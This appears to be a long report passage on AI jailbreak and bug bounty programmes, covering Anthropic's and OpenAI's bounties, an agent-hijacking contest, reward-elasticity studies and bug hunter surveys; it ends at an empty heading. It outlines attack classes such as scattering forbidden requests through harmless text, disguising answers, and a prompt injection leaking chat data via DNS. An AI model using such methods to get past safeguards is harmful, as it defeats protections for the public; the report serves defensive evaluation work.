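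Zhou and Hui's model assumes that the company suffers the full loss from an attack, which gives it a strong reason to pay for reports. This is the assumption that fits AI least well, because if a jailbreak helps someone build a weapon, most of the harm falls on people who have no connection with the developer. A developer that considered only its own losses would therefore offer too little for reports, perhaps far too little. Zhou and Hui find that fines for breaches lead companies to offer larger rewards, and making developers liable for harm from jailbreaks might have a similar effect.

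## Jailbreak bounties and prize contests as tests

A jailbreak bounty can reveal weaknesses before attackers exploit them, and it also tests the developer's safeguards. If capable people try for thousands of hours and fail, the developer has some reason to think attackers would fail too. Companies cite such results when they release a model. OpenAI, for example, points to internal and external jailbreak testing as evidence that GPT-6 Astra is much harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol. The strength of such evidence depends on who took part and what counted as success.

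### How an invited bounty works

A researcher applies and describes her experience. If the developer accepts her, she signs a confidentiality agreement and gets access to a model protected by the safeguards under test. She also gets a fixed set of forbidden questions, usually five to ten. To win the full reward, she must find a single method that gets a useful answer to every question.

The developer must define "useful", because a jailbroken model may give a vague or incomplete answer. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic did this:

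1. A model without safeguards answers each question.
2. A language model turns those answers into a rubric, a list of details that a full answer would contain.
3. A grading model counts how many of those details appear in the participant's answer.
4. The answer passes if it scores at least half as much as the unguarded model's answers do on average.

The library chatbot, for example, must not reveal the endings of detective novels. If an unguarded chatbot, asked how a murder was done, gives on average eight of the ten details in the rubric, a jailbroken answer needs at least four to pass.

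Developers might reasonably set different thresholds for what counts as a successful jailbreak. Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is, so two companies can both report that nobody found a universal jailbreak and mean different things.

### Anthropic's programme since 2024

In August 2024, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of safeguards it had not yet released (*Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*). The safeguards were classifiers, separate models that screen users' requests and the main model's answers. Anthropic trained them on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, which it calls a constitution. About 800 people applied, and Anthropic invited 405 of them based on their available time, experience and "demonstrated ethical judgment".

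In May 2025, Anthropic raised the maximum bounty to $25,000 for a newer version of the classifiers (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, 2025). It had said in 2024 that it planned to open the programme more widely, but it kept this round invitation-only to give participants prompt feedback. Later that month, it moved participants to its new Claude Opus 4 model.

Anthropic later raised the maximum reward to $35,000 and changed how it scaled payments. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), it paid more for methods that worked on every question and less for those that worked on only some. It also multiplied the reward by 1.05 for each especially detailed answer. These changes direct effort towards the most dangerous jailbreaks, but they give someone with a partial jailbreak less reason to report it.

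Under its March 2026 terms, Anthropic's programme runs continuously and pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak on biological questions. Anthropic accepts applications at any time and gives participants free access to a copy of its most advanced model, with the same classifiers that protect the public version. It also uses the programme to check whether its monitoring detects the attacks. A separate scheme on HackerOne lets security researchers submit jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks.

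Free access attracts some people who have no interest in jailbreaks. Cunningham and colleagues excluded users from their counts if the classifiers blocked 5% or less of their requests, because these users might have joined to use the model for something else. Anthropic at first handed out general credits but switched to a dedicated test version of the model, partly to prevent this.

### OpenAI's biology bounty

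In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared seven AI developers and listed only Anthropic as having a bounty for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI opened one the same month. Its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) set ten biological and chemical questions for ChatGPT Agent. It offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got all ten answered in a fresh conversation, and $10,000 for the first team to do it with several prompts. Applicants gave their affiliation, a short summary of their track record and a 150-word plan.

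The next round, in August, kept the ten questions and both prizes but moved to GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) added a requirement that the prompt not set off the company's moderation system. In the accompanying announcement, *GPT-5 bio bug bounty*, OpenAI sought people with experience in attacking AI systems, in security, or in chemical and biological risk.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the questions to five in April. It covered only GPT-5.5 in the desktop version of Codex and did not include the $10,000 prize. In July, OpenAI turned this round into a continuing private programme, starting with GPT-5.6, and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Past applicants could carry over without reapplying.

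Cutting the number of questions can make the prize much easier to win. A method with an independent 80% chance of working on each question will work on all ten about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), but on all five about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). OpenAI may have chosen harder questions for the shorter list, so the 2026 round was not necessarily easier.

OpenAI's rules up to April 2026 reserved the $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak. Someone who later found a different one could get only a smaller award at OpenAI's discretion, even though an attacker could have used either. Anthropic offers a reward for each new universal jailbreak, which gives later finders a better reason to report.

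### Results of Anthropic's first bounty and public challenge

Of the 405 people Anthropic invited in 2024, Sharma and colleagues counted 183 as active, meaning they sent at least 15 requests and had at least three blocked by the classifiers. The group included professors, experienced contractors and newcomers. The researchers estimated from usage logs and participants' own reports that the group spent 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Anthropic usually quotes "over 3,000 hours", a conservative figure from the low end of this range.

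Participants submitted 113 reports, and none passed on all ten questions. Nine reports passed on more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report passed on more than five questions, and no participant passed on more than six across all their reports. Over 30 reports passed on the easiest question and only four on the hardest. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total, including almost $3,000 for filling in surveys about hours worked.

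The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude. Refusing that much makes a safeguard much harder to break, and no company could sell a chatbot that behaved this way. Sharma and colleagues built a more practical version that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, but they tested it with automated attacks rather than through the bounty.

Anthropic then invited the public to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by constitutional classifiers. For a week in February 2025, anyone could try to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people took part, held more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours. For five days nobody got through all eight. On the last two days four entrants did, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another had come close.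 The four received $55,000 between them.

The public challenge used slightly fewer hours than the most likely estimate for the invited bounty, yet it produced a universal jailbreak. The invited bounty's result was therefore a poor guide to the next test of the same technique. This does not prove that open admission works better, because the questions, the feedback and probably the classifiers were different.

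### Results of later bounties

Cunningham and colleagues report on four later systems that Anthropic tested through its bounty, each with eight questions. They call an attack "high-risk" if it succeeded on more than five questions and universal if it succeeded on all eight.

| System | Attempts | High-risk attacks | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers that check questions and answers separately | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
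| One classifier that checks them together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Cheap first check, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Newest system, in use with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

Tests of the first system revealed two classes of attack, one that scattered a forbidden request through harmless text and one that disguised the answer. Both worked because neither classifier processed the whole exchange. Anthropic therefore redesigned the classifiers to evaluate each answer together with the question. The tests thus led to a general repair rather than a patch for one prompt, although nobody knows whether an attacker would have used the same methods.

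The newest system had the fewest high-risk attacks per attempt, but the numbers are small. If it were no better than the first system, testers would be expected to find about 3.7 high-risk attacks in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none and about a one-in-three chance of finding no universal jailbreak. The evidence of improvement is stronger for the three newer systems together, which had eight high-risk attacks in 993,000 attempts, against 13 in 695,000 for the first. This comparison is also imperfect because Anthropic replaced four of the questions and raised the rewards along the way.

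### The agent contest of 2025

Gray Swan, a company that runs an online arena for attacking AI systems, held a much larger contest with the UK AI Security Institute from 8 March to 6 April 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also sponsored it. The contest tested agents rather than chatbots. In 44 simulated settings, participants tried to make 22 models break their operators' rules, for instance by leaking another patient's medical records or making a forbidden purchase. Participants did not know which model they were attacking.

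According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get models to break their rules, and more than 62,000 of those attempts succeeded. Automated graders judged the attempts first, and human experts from the British institute and its American counterpart reviewed appeals. Every model repeatedly broke its rules for every kind of forbidden behaviour. Prompt injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct requests.

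The count of 62,000 successes overstates the number of separate weaknesses. Part of the $171,800 prize pool rewarded the number of successful attacks, so participants with a working method had good reason to reuse it with small changes. The whole pool averages less than $3 per success.

The contest's most worrying result was that successful attacks could be reused on other models. The researchers selected 4,700 of these attacks and tried them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. A single attempt produced violations for 20% to 60% of the forbidden behaviours, depending on the model, and ten attempts brought most models close to 100%. Attacks that worked on the most robust models tended to work on weaker ones too. An attacker could therefore develop a method against one company's agent and use it against another's.

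All these models date from early 2025 or before, and developers have since replaced them. The contest is better evidence that open competition can find weaknesses quickly than of how easily attackers can hijack today's agents.

### What "no universal jailbreak found" can prove

A test can prove that a jailbreak exists, but no number of failed hours can prove that none does. Failures can only limit how easy a jailbreak is likely to be to find. Suppose participants find universal jailbreaks at an average rate of r per hour. The chance that they find none in N hours is

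e^(−rN)

If successes occur at an average rate of r per hour, the chance of seeing none in N hours falls to 5% when rN is about 3. A test with no successes in N hours is therefore reasonable evidence, at the 95% confidence level, that the rate is below 3/N.

For the newest of Anthropic's four systems, Cunningham and colleagues estimate 1,736 hours of effort. Dividing by three gives one universal jailbreak per 580 hours, approximately. Ten people working 40-hour weeks would work 580 hours in about a week and a half. The result is therefore compatible with anything from a system that a small full-time team could expect to break within two weeks to one that nobody could break in years.

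The formula counts all hours equally, which makes the result look stronger than it is. The 183 active participants in the first bounty averaged about 26 hours each. On the system that first checked questions and answers together, the only universal jailbreak took one person 100 hours to find. If a jailbreak takes one person 100 hours of building on earlier attempts, many people who each give up after 26 hours may never find it, no matter how many hours they spend in total.

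The third system in the table shows most clearly that a bounty can miss jailbreaks. Participants made 569,000 attempts without finding a universal jailbreak, but Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty did find some, using substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty's result therefore reflected who took part as well as how strong the safeguards were, and Anthropic knew this only because it had also asked other people to try.

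A null result still shows that a casual user is unlikely to succeed in an afternoon, and it gives the developer a baseline for comparing later systems if the questions and rewards stay the same. The result goes out of date, however, because researchers keep inventing new kinds of attack.

### Partial successes

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, objected to how Anthropic presented its first result, arguing that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the ten questions would still reveal worrying gaps in the protection (Willison, 2025). The nine reports that passed on more than six questions support his point. An attacker may need only one of the answers, or could find the missing ones in a textbook.

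Sharma and colleagues reply that a person without expertise would need reliable help with many steps. In their simple model, an attacker works through a sequence of steps with a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each, matching the best participant's six out of ten. The chance of getting detailed answers for all ten steps of a ten-step project is then 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. They describe the model as illustrative, and it assumes that the steps are equally hard and independent. In the bounty, some questions were far easier than others. If the questions an attacker can get answered with a jailbreak are also the ones they cannot solve alone, their chance of success is much higher than 0.6%.

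Other evidence suggests that some passes overstated the danger. Participants in the first bounty often passed by exploiting the marking scheme. They reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, or got a very long answer that happened to contain enough of the listed details. Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers would have been much less useful than answers from the unguarded model.

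A jailbreak can also make the model less competent. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks on Claude Opus 4 using difficult but harmless science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and 49% with the other. Someone who cannot check the answers would have trouble using a model that is wrong more than half the time. But the gap between the two attacks is large, and the researchers expect that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

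### How contestants differ from attackers

In some ways a contestant has an easier task than a real attacker. Participants in the public challenge learned from an automated grader whether each answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left its classifiers unchanged for the week. Outside a contest, it could investigate users who repeatedly set off the classifiers and update them when it discovered a weakness. Participants in the invited bounty received a description of how the defences worked and, for most of the programme, could resubmit once after feedback.

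A determined attacker can also choose his own questions, combine several partial jailbreaks and keep trying for months. Contestants, however, have a financial reason to stop early. Sharma and colleagues note that participants were paid once their answers were half as detailed as the unguarded model's, so they might have found more powerful attacks with a better incentive.

Excluding survey payments, the first bounty paid about $92,000 for an estimated 4,720 hours, or roughly $19 an hour, which is modest for skilled work. Most of the money presumably went to a few people. An expert who could earn far more from consulting may have spent little time on it, whereas the low hourly rate would not deter a state intelligence agency.

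Selecting participants widens the gap between testers and real attackers. Anthropic looked for ethical judgement, and for its 2025 and April 2026 rounds OpenAI drew on a list of testers it already trusted. Companies have good reason to keep possible criminals away from a set of dangerous questions, but the testers they select may think differently from the people the safeguards are meant to stop.

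### The dispute over confidentiality

Anthropic lets participants disclose that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need permission to describe the questions, the classifiers, the models they tested or the other participants. The obligations are one-sided, because Anthropic may indefinitely store, share and publish whatever participants submit. OpenAI's confidentiality agreements cover all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

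The main reason for secrecy is that anyone can copy a published jailbreak and, as the agent contest suggests, often use it on several companies' models. Publishing after a fix is therefore less safe than it is for most conventional software flaws, because competitors' models may still be vulnerable after the developer that received the report has repaired its own. Publishing the questions would also let developers train their models to refuse those questions without making them safer in general. The organisers of the agent contest cited both misuse and overfitting as reasons for keeping their leaderboard private.

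The case against secrecy is that outsiders have to take the developer's word for the result. The developer chooses the questions, sets the pass mark and decides what counts as a universal jailbreak, and a participant who disagrees cannot publish the evidence. In 2026 Willison wondered whether Anthropic had ever dealt with a class of automated attacks that researchers had publicly described in 2023. Willison also noted that the company still said nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Claude Mythos. Similar doubts arise when a company disputes an outsider's claim, as Anthropic did over an alleged bypass of Claude Fable 5 (SecurityWeek).

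Secrecy can also leave other companies exposed, because participants need Anthropic's consent to warn a competitor about a jailbreak that works on both companies' models. A standing exception for private reports to affected developers would solve this without making the jailbreak public.

Limiting admission, like vetting access, may shut out self-taught people, since OpenAI's form asks for an affiliation. Those who do get in give up public credit for their work. Anthropic's public challenge partly addressed both problems by admitting anyone and later naming the winners.

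Withholding results is harder to justify than withholding prompts. Attackers gain very little from learning how many people took part, how long they spent and how many questions each report answered. Anthropic has published most of these figures, including the embarrassing footnote about outside experts, which makes its claims easier to assess. OpenAI announced its continuing programme in July 2026 without saying whether anyone had won a prize in the earlier rounds.

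### The missing comparison group

No contest described here had a comparison group that could show whether it diverted people from malicious exploitation. Measuring this would require knowing what similar people did when they had no bounty to enter. Anthropic and Gray Swan counted attempts and successes among people who had chosen to take part, so their counts don't show whether a participant would otherwise have misused a jailbreak, sold it, posted it online or never looked for one.

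The public challenge gives a small reason to doubt that money was the main attraction. Anthropic opened it on 3 February 2025 and announced the cash prizes two days later, so the first participants started with no promise of payment. Some may have worked harder after the announcement, but Anthropic did not publish daily figures that would show whether they did.

The 2024 bounty came closer to having a comparison group, because Anthropic turned away about 395 of its 800 applicants. Anthropic could not simply compare them with the people it accepted, because it had selected for experience and ethical judgement, which probably affect later behaviour. A future programme with more qualified applicants than places could choose among them by lottery, then count public jailbreaks and blocked attempts in both groups. It would need applicants' consent to track them, and people planning an attack would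 be the least likely to agree.

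## What payment records show about findings and pay

Companies that run bounties record the flaws they pay for, and some of the totals become public. OpenAI rewarded 409 findings through its security bounty between April 2023 and March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Studies of Google's and HackerOne's internal data are more detailed and can test whether higher rewards bring in more reports, though they mostly concern conventional software.

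### OpenAI's totals

Fortune (2023) reported the programme's running total the day after the launch, and eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* reported it when OpenAI raised its top reward in March 2025. The latest figure is from Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*, published a few days after the safety programme opened.

| Date | Findings rewarded so far | Average payment | Reported by |
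|---|---|---|---|
| 12 April 2023 | 14 | $1,287.50 | Fortune |
| Mid-June 2023 | 50 | About $786 | The Record |
| Late March 2025 | 209 | — | eWeek |
| Late March 2026 | 409 | — | Infosecurity Magazine |
| A few days later | 417 | $590.95 (previous three months) | Quinn |

OpenAI rewarded about 25 findings a month in the first two months of its bug bounty program, then fewer than eight a month until March 2025. Over the following year it rewarded almost 17 a month. The rise in the top reward from $20,000 to $100,000 may have contributed to the increase, but the average payment was lower in early 2026 than in June 2023. OpenAI also released new products that year, including ChatGPT Agent, which gave researchers more code to search.

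Almost certainly, nobody received the $100,000 maximum in the three months before Quinn's article, because 17 findings a month at an average of $590.95 would have totaled only about $30,000.

The safety programme has paid far less. Quinn reported two awards averaging $500. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* later reported six, with an average of $250 over the previous three months. That is the programme's minimum, so every award in those months must have been $250. If the first two awards were $500 each and the other four were $250 each, the programme had paid $2,000 for all six.

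According to the post, the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust. Other possibilities are that few people know about the programme or that OpenAI accepts too little. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right because OpenAI does not publish which reports it rejects or why. The post also dates the programme to July 2025, eight months before OpenAI announced it, so it is not certain how long the six awards took to accumulate.

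### From report to repair

Check Point Research, a team at a security company, found a prompt injection that could make ChatGPT leak private material from a user's conversation. The data left through the domain name system, which computers use to look up internet addresses, and the user saw no sign of it. OpenAI fixed the problem on 20 February 2026, its second major repair that week, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI patches flaw allowing silent data leakage from ChatGPT conversations*.

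The attack also needed a way to get the data out, so a developer can stop this kind of attack with a fix outside the model.

Another security company, Tenable, had trouble delivering its report. Tenable's notice, *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*, says the company asked OpenAI for a security contact on 23 December 2024 and got an automatic reply directing it to Bugcrowd. A week later Tenable explained that it could not use Bugcrowd, but OpenAI referred it there twice more. The notice listed no fix. A bounty's payment records may miss findings like this because the finder never submits them through the bounty.

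A flaw that Parameter, a security company, found in October 2026 has a fuller public timeline. It was a fault in ChatGPT's web code rather than a prompt injection. If someone opened a shared conversation that an attacker had prepared, the attacker could read that person's private chats and act through their account. The fault lay in MathLive, a component for typing formulas, which accepted messages without checking where they came from. Infobae's *Un fallo de ChatGPT permitía acceder a conversaciones privadas* (2026) gives these dates:

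- 18 October: Parameter reports the flaw through OpenAI's bounty.
- 21 October: OpenAI, having reproduced the attack, raises its severity rating to the higher of two levels.
- 26 October: ChatGPT's web versions block the attack.
- 28 October: Parameter publishes its findings.
- 31 October: MathLive releases a safer version for everyone who uses it.

OpenAI paid Parameter $5,000. Punto Informatico's *ChatGPT* gives the same figure, although both outlets seem to rely on Parameter's account. The final sum may be higher, because OpenAI later agreed to top up rewards for a 30-day period that covers the payment for this flaw, which was reported on 18 October.

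Parameter said it found no sign that anyone had used the flaw against real users. That is weak evidence that the report came before any attack, because Parameter had tested only its own accounts and OpenAI was in a better position to check.

Other serious findings earned similar sums. Hacktron, a security startup, received $6,500 for getting into OpenAI's internal code in July 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools, gaining access to employee accounts*. OpenAI reportedly fixed the problem within 14 hours. Uzonyi (2026) says in *Cross-Tenant Context Isolation Failure in ChatGPT* that he received $2,000 for a suspected leak between users and that OpenAI gave the leak its top severity rating.

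Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* calls OpenAI's old rewards fairly low compared with its competitors', and Simon Willison thought $5,000 might be too little for Parameter's flaw. All three finders reported anyway, but anyone who thought the rewards were too low and sold a flaw elsewhere would not appear in these records.

### Google's natural experiment

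In July 2024, Google raised rewards in its main bounty programme, which had barely changed since 2013. The maximum for flaws in its most sensitive systems rose from $31,337 to $101,010. Google did not change rewards for its least sensitive systems or in two other programmes, one for abuse of its products and one for its open-source software.

In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) treated the increase as a natural experiment, in which an event affects one group but not a similar one. The researchers work at Google and used its internal records for the 18 months before the increase and the six months from July 2024. Over those two years, 487 people found 957 separate flaws in the main programme, and 199 people found 367 in the comparison programmes.

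The researchers calculated the price elasticity, which is the percentage change in findings divided by the percentage change in average pay. An elasticity of 0.2 means that doubling average pay brings in about 20% more findings. The table gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Type of finding | Per month before | Per month after | Rise in average pay | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, main programme | About 37 | About 50 | About 170% | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
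| Most sensitive systems | 0.33 | 3.33 | 124% | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |
| Exceptionally good reports | 1.50 | 5.66 | 128% | 2.16 (0.70 to 9.00) |
| All, comparison programmes | 14.88 | 16.5 | 76% | 0.14 (−0.70 to 1.80) |

The overall increase of 13 findings a month has a confidence interval of about 4 to 22. In their main results, Wang and colleagues combine Google's main programme with a separate one for its cloud products, which Google launched in October 2024 with its own publicity. When they removed all the cloud flaws, the overall increase disappeared. This check is not conclusive, because a large grant in December may have hidden an effect by drawing top researchers away from the main programme.

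The evidence is stronger for the most sensitive systems, where findings still rose when the researchers excluded cloud flaws. People found six flaws in these systems in the 18 months before the pay increase and 20 in the six months after it. At a constant rate, they would have found six or seven of the 26 flaws in the last six months, and finding 20 by chance would be extremely unlikely.

The size of the effect is much less certain. If people had found nine flaws before the increase instead of six, the monthly rate would have risen by 567% rather than 900%. The confidence interval is wide because these numbers are small.

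Average pay is also an imperfect measure of the rewards on offer, because it rises when people happen to find more valuable flaws. It rose by 76% in the comparison programmes even though Google had not changed their advertised rewards. Using the advertised maximum, which rose by 222%, instead of average pay would reduce the elasticity for the most sensitive systems from 7.24 to about 4.

Severe findings responded less to the higher rewards. Google's reviewers rate severity, meaning how much damage an attack could do, separately from how sensitive the affected system is. Findings rated high or critical in severity rose by 5.6 a month, but their elasticity was only 0.26 (0.08 to 0.65), and their share of all findings did not clearly change. The higher rewards seem to have affected where people searched more than how severe their findings were.

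### Where the extra findings came from

After the pay increase, people who had already taken part in Google's programme found fewer flaws overall but more in the most sensitive systems. The number of newcomers hardly changed, but a small group of them were unusually productive. Wang and colleagues suggest that these newcomers had more experience or better tools, worked harder because the pay was higher, or came from other companies' bounty programmes.

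These are all movements between lawful activities. The researchers had no information about what the newcomers had done before or what else they were doing, so a criminal who started reporting to Google would look the same in the data as a researcher who had moved from Microsoft's bounty.

Exploit brokers, which buy flaws and may resell them to attackers, offer far more money than bounties do, but for a narrower selection of flaws. Wang and colleagues could not check whether brokers changed their prices during the study. Google's records also would not show a fall in sales to brokers.

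The study does not settle the question of pre-emption either, because Google's engineers or automated tools might have found some of the same flaws, and the researchers had no data on what internal testing would have caught. They also did not know how many flaws were in the software at any time, so newly released code could explain part of the rise.

### Elasticity on HackerOne

*Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021) uses more than 3,800 observations from August 2014 to January 2020, each covering one HackerOne programme in one month. Ng worked for HackerOne, which benefits if companies believe that a modest budget is enough for a useful bounty.

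They estimated an elasticity of 0.1 to 0.2 for a typical programme. In one of their main models, raising the average reward from B₁ to B₂ adds this many valid reports a month:

0.79 × ln(B₂/B₁)

Doubling the reward therefore adds 0.79 × ln 2, or about 0.55 reports. The median programme received four valid reports a month, so this is an increase of about 14%.

The result is close to Google's overall elasticity of 0.21, but in both studies the reward for a flaw is hard to separate from its severity. Severe flaws earn more and are harder to find, so a month with a high average reward may have few findings even if money is a strong incentive. Sridhar and Ng could not control for severity and think they probably underestimated the elasticity. HackerOne staff told them that the best hackers respond more to money than newcomers do, which fits Google's results for its most sensitive systems.

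Sridhar and Ng estimate that financial companies receive about 2.3 fewer valid reports a month than otherwise similar companies. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, has suggested that some hackers compare a bounty with what they could earn from criminals. Stolen social media logins are worth little on the black market, whereas flaws at banks are easy to turn into money. If he is right, this could help explain why financial companies receive fewer reports.

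Stamos's explanation is plausible, but banks may instead have fewer flaws, because a breach costs them more and they spend more on preventing one. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations. The paper is also inconsistent about statistical significance. Its main table marks one estimate for finance as significant at the 1% level, while the abstract says the industry differences are not significant at the 5% level.

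OpenAI's reward increase of November 2026 could provide a similar test for AI. The midpoints of its main reward ranges rose by more than 300% on average, so an elasticity of 0.1 to 0.2 would imply roughly 30% to 60% more findings, or about 22 to 27 a month instead of 17. This projection is rough because researchers may respond differently to such a large change. OpenAI could publish monthly counts by severity, with prompt injections listed separately, so outsiders could see which findings increased.

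### Public and private programmes

Public programmes on HackerOne attract 3.5 times as many hackers as private ones on average, but they receive about ten times as many invalid reports. Most companies therefore choose their testers by running private programmes, which made up 79% of programmes according to figures that Sridhar and Ng cite.

In two of the models, public programmes received about one more valid report a month than private ones. Suppose a private programme receives four valid and four invalid reports a month. If a public programme received five valid reports and ten times as many invalid ones, 40, only 11% of its reports would be valid, compared with half for the private programme. The extra valid report might still justify sorting through the additional invalid ones if it revealed a serious flaw.

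The comparison does not show what would happen if a given company made its programme public. All the programmes in the study began as private, and companies usually go public when they are satisfied with the early results. The programmes that went public might therefore have done better than the others even if they had stayed private. A third model, which compares each programme with itself over time, gives a larger estimate, but it is so uncertain that the true effect could be zero.

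For ordinary flaws in AI products, an open programme can reach finders the company would never have thought to invite. It also brings in invalid reports, and how much staff time these take depends on how quickly staff can reject them.

### Fewer findings as a programme ages

Programmes usually receive fewer valid reports as they get older. In the model that compares each programme with itself over time, Sridhar and Ng found that a programme received 0.128 fewer reports a month for every month it aged. After 20 months, it would receive 2.56 fewer reports a month, a large drop when the median is four. Their models without this comparison found a much smaller effect that could be due to chance.

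The simplest explanation for the decline is that people find the easy flaws first. Companies can offset the decline by adding systems to test or by paying more. HackerOne has found that payments tend to rise as a programme ages, though not necessarily by enough to keep people interested.

When bounty payments fall, the totals cannot show whether flaws have become harder to find or researchers have moved to another programme. The hours of testing per finding could show this, and Anthropic already estimates testing hours for its jailbreak bounties.

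AI programmes may decline more slowly because developers often release new models and features. If the busy first two months of OpenAI's programme are excluded, the company rewarded more findings in the year to March 2026 than in the previous two years combined.

### AI-generated reports

Bug bounty programs received many worthless reports even before AI could write them. According to Wang and colleagues, most reports to Google do not lead to a confirmed flaw, and the vast majority of newcomers never find one. AI makes the problem worse by making it easier to try.

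A dishonest or careless reporter has a financial reason to submit a report if

aB > c

where a is the chance that the company accepts it, B is the reward and c is the cost of producing it. A 1% chance of a $500 reward is worth $5. Few people would spend three hours writing a report for that, but some would spend a minute generating one.

Checking these reports takes up the company's staff time. Suppose a small team can check 40 reports a month and receives 40, ten of them valid. If another 120 worthless AI-generated reports arrive and the team checks 40 at random, it will reach only two or three of the ten valid ones. The rest wait longer to be checked, which gives attackers more time to find the same flaws.

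The curl project responded to such reports by ending its bounty in January 2026, as Clubic reported. This removes the profit from mass submissions, but also the reward for skilled researchers. Sridhar and Ng studied only programmes that offered cash, so the low elasticities above do not show that a project can stop paying without losing useful reports.

OpenAI's bonus for high-quality reports encourages careful work but doesn't penalize worthless submissions. Help Net Security reports that the company also runs a "Defense Factory," in which engineers use its models to find and reproduce flaws and test fixes. Automated reproduction could help staff clear a backlog of reports about ordinary software flaws, because a program can often check whether an attack works.

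Some reports about AI systems are harder to check. Uzonyi describes a "hallucination–breach ambiguity problem," in which text that looks like another user's private data could be a real leak or something the model made up. Running the same prompt again may not settle the question, because the model can give a different answer each time. Staff may have to search internal records for a match, which an outside researcher cannot do.

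## What researchers and former offenders say about their choices

Payment records show how many flaws people reported, but not why they reported them or what else they considered doing. Interviews and surveys can help answer those questions. In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem*, Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023) put such questions to people who hunt for flaws in conventional software.

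### What bug hunters want

In 2019 the researchers asked 56 bug bounty hunters to list everything that affected their decisions about bounties. They condensed the answers into 54 factors, and another 159 hunters rated each one's importance. Most of the 159 probably came from 586 people whom the researchers messaged because they had a public bug report on HackerOne or Bugcrowd. The researchers also interviewed 24 hunters for an average of 43 minutes each.

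A rating scale does not show whether the step from "moderately" to "very" important is as large as the step from "very" to "extremely". Akgul and colleagues therefore looked only at which of two factors a hunter rated higher. From these comparisons they estimated a worth, π, for each factor, so that the chance of a hunter preferring factor j to factor k is

πⱼ / (πⱼ + πₖ)

The table gives their estimates for the ten benefits of bug hunting. The last column shows the formula's result for money and each of the other nine benefits.

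| Benefit | Worth | Chance that a hunter prefers money |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 0.191 | — |
| Learning | 0.170 | 53% |
| Enjoyment | 0.140 | 58% |
| Legal safe harbour | 0.118 | 62% |
| Flexible work | 0.095 | 67% |
| Career | 0.091 | 68% |
| Community | 0.071 | 73% |
| Altruism | 0.062 | 75% |
| Reputation | 0.048 | 80% |
| Merchandise and other non-cash rewards | 0.013 | 94% |

Money is bug hunters' main motive, but only slightly ahead of learning. Eight of the 24 interviewees said something else mattered more to them than money, and four would report a flaw even if no one paid them. One looked for programmes that offered no cash because he found flaws more easily there. Of the 115 hunters who gave their yearly bounty income in the rating survey, 90 made less than about $30,000, including 33 who made less than about $1,000.

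The low rank of reputation weakens the case for offering public credit in place of part of the reward. Learning may be a better substitute. Eighteen interviewees said they learned by reading other people's published reports, though they did not insist that every programme allow publication. People who hunt software flaws can work for a secretive company and still learn from reports about other companies. Jailbreak hunters have less to read because Anthropic and OpenAI require participants in their jailbreak bounties to keep their findings confidential.

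### Slow replies and disputed severity

Hunters rated slow or missing replies as the worst of 16 challenges. Disappointing responses, such as a lower severity rating and a smaller reward than they expected, ranked second, and unclear scope ranked third. Sixteen of the 24 interviewees recalled disagreeing with a company's assessment of a flaw. Five suspected companies of tricking hunters to avoid paying. One described a company that asked for more information, fixed the flaw, lowered its severity and stopped answering him.

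Akgul and colleagues heard only the hunters' side of these disputes. Nine interviewees partly blamed hunters, mostly for unclear reports, and one admitted he sometimes forgot to read a programme's full scope before submitting.

Two interviewees said they may leave a flaw unreported to avoid an argument about scope. A third said that exploiting flaws himself became more attractive when a programme frustrated him, although the paper does not report that he did so. This fits the economic models, in which a finder who doubts that the company will accept his report has less reason to make one. But three people are too few to show how common such thoughts are, and each interviewee had time to discuss only some of the factors.

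If these three are at all typical, a company could keep some reports from going astray by answering emails about them. Akgul and colleagues recommend more staff or, failing that, regular updates on each report. Fear of legal threats ranked second to last among the challenges, perhaps because most of these hunters already worked under published rules.

### How people enter the field

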